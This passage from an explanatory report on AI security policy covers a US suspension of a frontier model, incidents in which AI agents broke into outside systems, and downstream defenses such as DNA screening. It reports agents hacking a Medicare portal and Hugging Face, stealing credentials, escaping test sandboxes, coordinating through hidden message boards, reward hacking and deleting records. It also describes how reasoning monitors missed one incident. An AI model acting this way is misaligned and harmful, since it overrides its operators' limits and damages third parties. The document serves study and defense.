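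This argument justifies a pause of a few days. It is a weaker defense of the restrictions on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. By the time they ended, Anthropic and Amazon had gone through the evidence with the government.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no one could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

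Its later tests support the main claim. The weaker models that could reproduce everything in Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so the jailbreak would have given Chinese intelligence officers nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 supporting Anthropic's position, and PYMNTS later reported more than 120 signatures.

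Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that the model had identified flaws. The June 30 account added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit one. It is unclear whether the company refused a reasonable request. Reuters' source said the administration first contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the order, in which case the company had only hours to respond.

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the new order as vindication. Lutnick gave no technical reasons for the order, which made it hard to dispel the suspicion that it was a punishment, though none of this proves that it was.

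Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this kind of power days earlier.

### Nationality and availability

The order relied on a test of nationality because export law has no test of intent. If the man with the toxic agent is an American, the letter left him free to keep asking Fable 5 questions, but it barred Legion's Canadian programmers from doing so. Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped a determined spy. The activist who ran a campaign on stolen API keys would have appeared to be each key's owner, and an intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a company in Delaware. Nationality is some evidence of who might be working for a rival state, but very few foreign customers are.

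Protecting the models meant deliberately making them unavailable to every customer. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own networks lost access the same evening as everyone else. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

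The shutdown worked because the weights were on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A similar order about Kimi K2.7 would have had no effect on copies that people were already running.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had first had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before an interim control.

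Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, addressed part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters don't require the sign-off from other departments that license applications do. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether the separate power over emerging technologies has its own requirements. Kessler also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He indicated that the analysis was CAISI's job, and Anthropic says CAISI thought well of the safeguards.

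Members of both parties wanted clearer rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation would mean more security. The June 2 executive order on voluntary government previews of new models had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

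Spencer Fane notes that the letter ending the controls has no criteria for bringing them back and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. By contrast, a scientist can appeal if the government refuses them access to anthrax.

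## What if the model does harm without being asked?

Logins, bans and export orders restrict the people who use a model. But in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organizations' computers, though no user had wanted them to.

| Where the models got in | When | Who noticed first | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 |
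| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 20 |
| Three organizations, during Anthropic's tests | April onward | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27 (two of the three) |

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case began when OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

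Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or passwords, or that it kept any access.

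OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed a report to an inbox meant for members of the public who find security flaws, and staff there opened the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI has since apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that agents had accessed at least five Australian government sites, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide.

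### Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face went much further. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and the agents went looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran code on 41 workers in the live system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters of servers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, also took part.

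OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had saved. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In May, an agent in training tried to break out of its environment to finish a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete offline. Other agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around then. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4, responders found that agents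 had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

After the break-in, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model, and stopped training anything derived from it. It is rebuilding its research systems with several independent barriers, monitoring the models' written reasoning more closely, and putting incident response under central control.

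### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, all in hacking exercises run with the evaluation company Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

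- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software library. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
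- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A much wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

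The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. A congressional letter to the company, published by Rep. Casar's office, says that the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes. Software now blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution and tell the model which systems are off-limits.

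### Whose security failed?

Hugging Face lost confidentiality when the agents took its code and credentials, and integrity when they altered one of its private repositories. The weak points were flaws in its software and passwords that users had left exposed online, both familiar problems. The standard definitions of confidentiality and integrity apply whether the intruder is a person or a program.

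They apply less well to the developers. Anthropic suffered no breach of its own, even though the attacks came from its tests, because those tests ran on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive systems. OpenAI did lose control of part of its research network, but to its own agents rather than an outsider, and customers' data was unaffected.

The Medicare breach, like the July break-in, seems to be an "SI control incident" as NIST, NSA and CISA use the term, because nobody had told the agent to hack a health portal. Services Australia could record it as a cybersecurity incident while OpenAI recorded it as a control incident. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. Its staff had told the models to break into a target and had not limited where they could look, so it is debatable whether the models attacked the wrong company without being told to.

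### The model as an insider

In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, commented on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline on misuse. The draft already covered disloyal employees, and IST proposed treating the model as a possible insider threat too, because agents with legitimate access might drift from their intended task and even collude to get around controls. It called research on this "underdeveloped". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did much of what IST had described.

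The comparison is useful because the agents, like the hospital's records clerk, started with valid access. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the software store, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. The hospital's remedies carry over better to agents than to customers, because an agent's behavior, like a clerk's, can be compared with its assigned job.

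But a clerk has a legal identity, so the hospital can sue the clerk and the police can make an arrest, while nobody can sue or arrest an agent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that Australia's federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

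A clerk also works under an employer's rules, and knows without being told that the hospital next door is off-limits. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment incorrectly and didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic now wants testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

Unlike the hospital's clerk, a model is its developer's product. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. Insider-threat programs treat the employer as the party whose trust was abused, but a developer has shaped its model's conduct and may be selling the model to others, so it has a motive to prefer mild explanations of what the model did. The developer can also investigate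 in a way no hospital can, by rerunning the model from the same moment many times and changing the evidence in front of it.

### Why controls on customers did not help

A model that can find and exploit flaws is dangerous when a criminal uses it, and also when it meets an obstacle while working alone. The CSIS guide compares a model's help to adding rungs to a customer's ladder, but the July agents carried out much of their attacks themselves. Vetting customers wouldn't have prevented these incidents, because no customers were involved, and guarding the weights wouldn't have helped, because the weights stayed where they were. A cap on outgoing data that delays a thief by 23 days would hardly slow an agent, because an attack sends out far less data than copying the weights does.

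Filters might have helped, but the developers had switched them off to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says its standard filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work, and Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. Both claims are plausible because the tasks were openly about hacking.

The Medicare agent's task was about spending on skin medicines, so a filter that checked only the request would have allowed it. A safeguard has to check each action. OpenAI sells a version of this safeguard with its coding agent. A second model reviews risky steps before they run, and in preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions.

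### Faulty tests or faulty models?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had been told to break in and that they were offline, so, on this view, they mistook real companies for part of the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the OpenAI intrusion, also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

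Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its argument, acknowledging that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

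In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

OpenAI attributes its incident to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. But "outlier" is harder to accept after an attempted breakout over a spreadsheet in May and the Medicare breach in June, neither of which began as a hacking exercise. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing had become more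 common during training.

Neither company found that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. In the records, models went too far to finish a task, which is a fault in the models as well as in the tests. Claude reached real companies through an open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But customers often give agents internet access on purpose. AISI did so in one of its own tests, and Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions there too. Customers' versions have more protection. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and software cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

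Both companies also monitor what models write while reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

### Inquiries and proposed rules

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents behaved between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including to records from outside the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from its investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to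 speed up its own development?*

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. The government hasn't released the full review, apparently for national security reasons. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but don't create a duty to report.

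A reporting deadline would have fixed only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, but the company took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, and a duty to report what it knew would have started only then. The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This could give companies a reason to look for breaches sooner, if the courts treated searching a company's own test records as a reasonable step.

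## Is it better to defend the targets than to control the model?

A better-defended Medicare portal would have kept out OpenAI's agent, as well as a malicious customer or a thief running a stolen model. Some researchers conclude that governments and companies should put most of their effort into protecting targets, because the same protection works whatever model an attacker uses.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made this case most fully. They set it out in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

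### Harm depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The text is ordinary, and the danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The model would have to refuse to write emails to be sure of never helping a phisher. They say that building a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They make exceptions to this argument for a few outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

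*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, concludes that the "primary defenses against misuse must be located downstream of models". Downstream here means the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, the downstream defenses are email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training. Security teams developed these against human criminals, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

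On this view, the ordinary Cybersecurity Framework is already the right tool, as long as every potential victim uses it. If the hospital patches its server, monitors its network and keeps good backups, it matters much less whether the intruders have a chatbot. The Thwart focus area of NIST's draft AI profile is based on the same idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open weights. They think it is nearly impossible to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it is brittle, because if a country's main protection is that few people have a dangerous model, a single theft of the weights removes that protection for everyone. They prefer *resilience*, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant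 and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A leak does not weaken defenses of this kind, such as the hospital's email filter.

The phishing argument was strongest when a model wrote one email at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an attack is harmful because of how its steps fit together, and that this information exists only in the attacker's software. That still applies when people split a project into innocent-looking pieces. It applies less well when an agent carries out the whole break-in, as Claude did for GTG-1002, because the agent sees most of the steps, even if its operators lie about having permission. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the first essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are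 unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company hosting a closed model can detect misuse by reviewing an account's history, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model. They object more to giving models extra information about users so that the models can judge intent. That would break the principle of least privilege and create a store of personal data that thieves could target.

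### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a new capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or run important software. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and health care providers, in more than 15 countries.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about the first month. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security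 teams*.

Fixing vulnerabilities has gone much more slowly than finding them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released, compared with more than 135,000 vulnerabilities found by the partners and by Anthropic's own scanning. That is about 7%, if each patch fixes one flaw. The partner figures come from only 33 organizations, so Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

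Anthropic publishes more detail about the open-source software it scans itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws identified by Claude, before any check | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

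The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers after an outside check. Somebody else had already reported some of the other 4,000 or so confirmed flaws, but many were waiting because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report them. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws in widely used software would be very useful to an attacker, so Anthropic has to guard it almost as carefully as the model.

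Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, when Anthropic counted only serious flaws, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530, or 14%. The counts cover different kinds of flaw, but they suggest maintainers have not been catching up.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. The true average is probably longer, because 455 of the 530 flaws were still open and the figure can include only those already fixed. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code move faster. Business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

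VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, criticizes the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, Patrick Garrity counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in early September. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629, but both figures are small compared with the number of flaws reported. Maintainers of the heavily audited program curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, which leaves maintainers to check its findings. They accepted six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

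Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities that he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if the head start worked, because defenders would have fixed flaws before attackers could use them. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers have found but nobody has cataloged.

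On this evidence, the restricted release worked well for finding flaws, and it helped organizations that own their code and employ people to fix it. It has helped much less with widely used software that few people are paid to maintain. A fix protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track installation.

### Shorter deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker privately and waits before publishing the details. Anthropic has allowed 90 days. For reports it sends from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic said the old policies "assumed that fixes moved at human speed" and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. It now sees flaws being rediscovered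 more often as models improve.

If other people's models are finding the same flaws, keeping them secret for long protects users less, because attackers may already know about them. But publishing after 30 days alerts every attacker to any flaw the maintainer hasn't fixed. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, which should help, though the maintainer still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

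### Targets that nobody can patch

Anthropic expects some fixes to take longer than its deadline. Software in critical infrastructure is hard to update, and some flaws are in the shared standards that define how internet programs communicate, so many companies have to change their products together. A hospital with an infusion pump whose maker has gone out of business can put the pump on a separate network but can't repair it.

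People are the hardest targets to defend. The man with the toxic agent is attacking a person, who has no security team and can't be updated the way a computer can. For poisons and diseases, downstream defense mostly means keeping dangerous materials away from attackers and treating people who are exposed.

Defenders also face a numerical disadvantage. Suppose the hospital's systems have 20 serious flaws, and it has a 95% chance of fixing each one before an attacker tries it. If those chances are independent, the hospital has a 64% chance of leaving at least one open.

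Getting in is only the first step, though. AISI's simulated theft from a corporate network took 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step, they would detect about 97% of intruders who needed all 32. A defender may need to catch only one mistake, which favors the hospital if someone is watching the network at night and can act before the data leaves. Many hospitals can't afford that monitoring.

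In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk". They want AI-assisted security testing for these organizations and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. They also concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

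They point out that defenders have adapted to a similar jump in capability before. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years outperformed people at finding certain flaws. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. A working exploit helps a defender decide which flaw to fix first, but it helps an attacker more directly.

Defending the targets also shifts costs from developers to others. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it, but see no legal way to make them. Under this approach, hospitals pay for night staff and volunteers repair software, while the chatbot company earns money from the model.

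### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defenses at the stages where a would-be attacker has to obtain materials. One such stage is DNA synthesis. Many laboratories no longer extract the genes they need from living things. They send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. A careful company handles an order roughly as follows:

1. It asks who the customer is, where they work and where the DNA will go, and checks the name against government lists of people and organizations it may not supply.
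2. Its software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Because different DNA can carry the instructions for the same protein, the software also compares the proteins.
3. If there is a match, a biologist reviews it. Many matches are harmless, since dangerous organisms share most of their genes with harmless relatives.
4. If the match is a real concern, the company asks the customer to explain the work, and may ask the customer's institution to confirm it.
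5. The company fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record and reports suspicious requests to the authorities.

DNA suppliers' checks examine both the material and the buyer, much like the trusted-access programs for AI models. They also cover people who never used a chatbot. Unlike a chatbot company, a DNA supplier knows exactly what the customer will receive, because the dangerous item is the DNA being ordered.

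In the United States, the screening of DNA orders developed as a voluntary practice. The health department first issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but no replacement had appeared by the end of the year, and no federal law required DNA companies to screen their orders. The 2024 framework would also have shortened the stretches of DNA that companies check from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026, but Trump's order put that schedule in doubt.

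The most obvious gap is that a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves. A company that checks only its own orders can't see what the same customer has bought elsewhere. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported obtaining disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from almost all of the 38 suppliers they tried.

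AI also makes screening harder. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening programs missed many of them. The makers of those programs released updates, which still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Screening programs therefore need continued patching, as other software does.

Screening would not have stopped the man with the toxic agent, because he was working with chemicals. Controls on the sale of chemicals might have stopped him early on, but by the time he turned to the chatbot he needed only an explanation. Controls on materials are a strong defense when someone is starting out, but they weaken as the person gets closer to finishing.

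The U.S. AI Safety Institute largely accepts the point about materials. In its draft guideline on models, it acknowledges, as a difficulty with its approach, that existing measures such as controls on physical materials with both peaceful and harmful uses "may be substantially more determinative of real-world risks". It still asks developers to manage misuse, presumably because those controls have gaps.

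### The speed of defense and the spread of capability

The dispute is over how long controls can hold back a capability, and whether defenders can finish their work in that time. Nobody in it thinks that a developer can keep a capability to itself forever, or that defenders need no time.

Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and its developer gives it only to defenders. An open model that can do the same appears seven months later. The defenders need nine months: one to find a flaw, one to report it, three to fix it and four to get the fix installed. Users are therefore exposed for two months. The developer and its government could close the gap by delaying the open model for two more months, or the software's users could close it by installing the fix in two months instead of four. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that controls on models and defense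 of targets can do the same job.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous model helps little if nobody uses the time to fix flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by about six to seven months. At that rate, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview around the time of Anthropic's November count, when 88% of the reported flaws were still unfixed. Open models may take longer this time, because Mythos Preview was such a large advance.

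Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if controls provide only a few months' delay, resilience is the urgent priority. That follows for software, but it is less clear for poisons and pandemics, where defenders may need years to build up vaccines and treatments and to get every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders. A delay of a few months is too short to finish that work, but each month still reduces the time during which people are exposed.

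Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a political weakness in their proposal. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the US government is good at any of these. An official can restrict a handful of companies with a letter, as Lutnick did. But they argue that a government that relies on such letters will need ever stricter ones as models get cheaper to train.

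Better measurements would narrow the disagreement. For software, the most useful would compare how long hospitals and other ordinary organizations take to install a fix with how long a widely available model takes to turn that fix into an attack. If installation takes weeks and the attack takes days, faster repairs by maintainers won't be enough. It would also help to know how often separate teams find the same flaw. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November, but some of these may be flaws that Claude found twice.

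For biology, inspectors could place test orders without warning and publish the share that companies catch each year. Researchers could also run a trial in which volunteers have to obtain harmless substitutes for controlled materials themselves. Hong and colleagues supplied their volunteers with everything, so their trial can't show whether buying the materials is harder than using them.

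## What do the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions mean when the asset is the hazard?

A developer that accepts some responsibility for harm to outsiders has to make it part of the daily work of its security staff, who may already organize that work by the CSF's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Suppose the chatbot company builds a new model called Heron and offers it only by hosted access. Once Heron has a way into a small, poorly defended company network, it can take over the rest of the network without help. It usually fails against well-defended networks and rarely finds previously unknown flaws.

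### Govern

Under Govern, leaders ordinarily decide how much cybersecurity risk the company will accept and put it in writing. NIST describes four tiers of rigor, and a company at the top tier bases its budget on its own tolerance for risk. But much of the loss from Heron would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose network a customer takes over.

NIST expects companies to consider the needs of outside stakeholders, and the hospital could count as one, but the company decides how much weight to give it. For Heron, the Govern function has to include a limit on harm to outsiders that the company can't relax to earn more revenue. For example, the board could adopt and publish a release rule before training begins. The rule could bar public release of any version that lets a person without security training take over a network like the hospital's, and give a named officer outside the sales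 department the power to block a release.

A company should set its limit on dangerous capabilities before training, because once it has paid for training, it has a strong reason to decide that the danger is tolerable. It could still change the limit later. The CSF's Govern outcomes include meeting legal requirements, so a government could set the limit instead.

### Identify

Under Identify, staff keep inventories of hardware, software, services and data. Heron's entry might list its version, servers and owner, but it would not show whether the model can take over a network.

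Capability tests have to supply the missing information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run them at three points: before adding safeguards, to find the most the model can do; after adding them; and as close to release as possible, in case later training has made the model more capable. For Heron, the control would be to attach a dated test result to every version in the inventory, with the result expiring whenever the company trains the model further. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since a newer version solved a range that the earlier one had failed.

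A short test gives little assurance. Suppose Heron, with its safeguards on, fails in all ten attempts to take over a test network. A model that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one such test in 20. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

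### Protect

Protect ordinarily means keeping unauthorized people out and preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Heron needs three boundaries, because each deals with a different person:

- *Around the weights.* Isolated servers and a cap on outgoing data hinder a thief.
- *Around the users.* Vetting keeps someone with an ordinary paid account from getting the less restricted version meant for security teams.
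- *Around the outputs.* Checks on each answer and action can stop a customer who has passed every other check.

The hospital's intruders could get past the second boundary by setting up a front company, so the third has to work even against approved customers. One CSF outcome, about protecting networks and environments from unauthorized "access and usage", comes close to covering the third boundary, but a customer may use Heron's answers on somebody else's network.

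One control at the output boundary would check the target as well as the customer. Before Heron takes any step of an attack against a network, the customer would have to prove that they control it, for example by adding a code from the company to the network's public address records. Website owners already do something similar to get security certificates. The hospital's IT contractor could add the code with the hospital's help, but the intruders could not unless they already controlled those records.

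An attacker could get around the check by disguising the target's address, or by asking for attack code to use later without Heron. The check also does nothing about the man with the toxic agent, because his target isn't a network.

### Detect

Staff usually look for unusual activity and signs of intrusion, and a valid login from a familiar place reassures them. Much of the misuse of Heron will happen inside valid sessions, so the company has to look at what users are doing with the model, across sessions and accounts.

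A useful control would group requests by the network they concern. On Monday, one account asks for a script that lists the computers on an organization's network. On Thursday, a second account asks for a copy of the same organization's login page, and a week later a third asks for help sorting a list of its passwords. Each request could be innocent, but together they cover several stages of one attack. The control would also flag legitimate testers, since they do the same things. The company could set aside cases where the customer has proved that they control the network, so reviewers would have fewer accounts to examine.

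Reviewers also need to know when a suspicious session becomes an incident. Under the CSF, each organization defines its own criteria, and the usual definitions don't clearly cover a customer who uses a working model to attack someone else. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a broader definition. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a *national security case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then be an incident.

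One claim in Heron's case might be that it can't help a technically able person with no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If such a customer did so with its help, that would count as an incident for the company even if the hospital had noticed nothing. Near misses would count too. The same rule would then cover misuse and malfunction, which isn't true of the current definitions. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and if they were vague, few events would count as incidents.

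### Respond

After an ordinary break-in, staff contain the damage, remove the intruder, and try to keep the service running. If Heron is helping customers attack other people, staff also have to contain the service.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists corrections that a developer can make after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses or shutting the model down. All of these reduce someone's access, so the loss of availability that normally counts as a breach becomes a safeguard.

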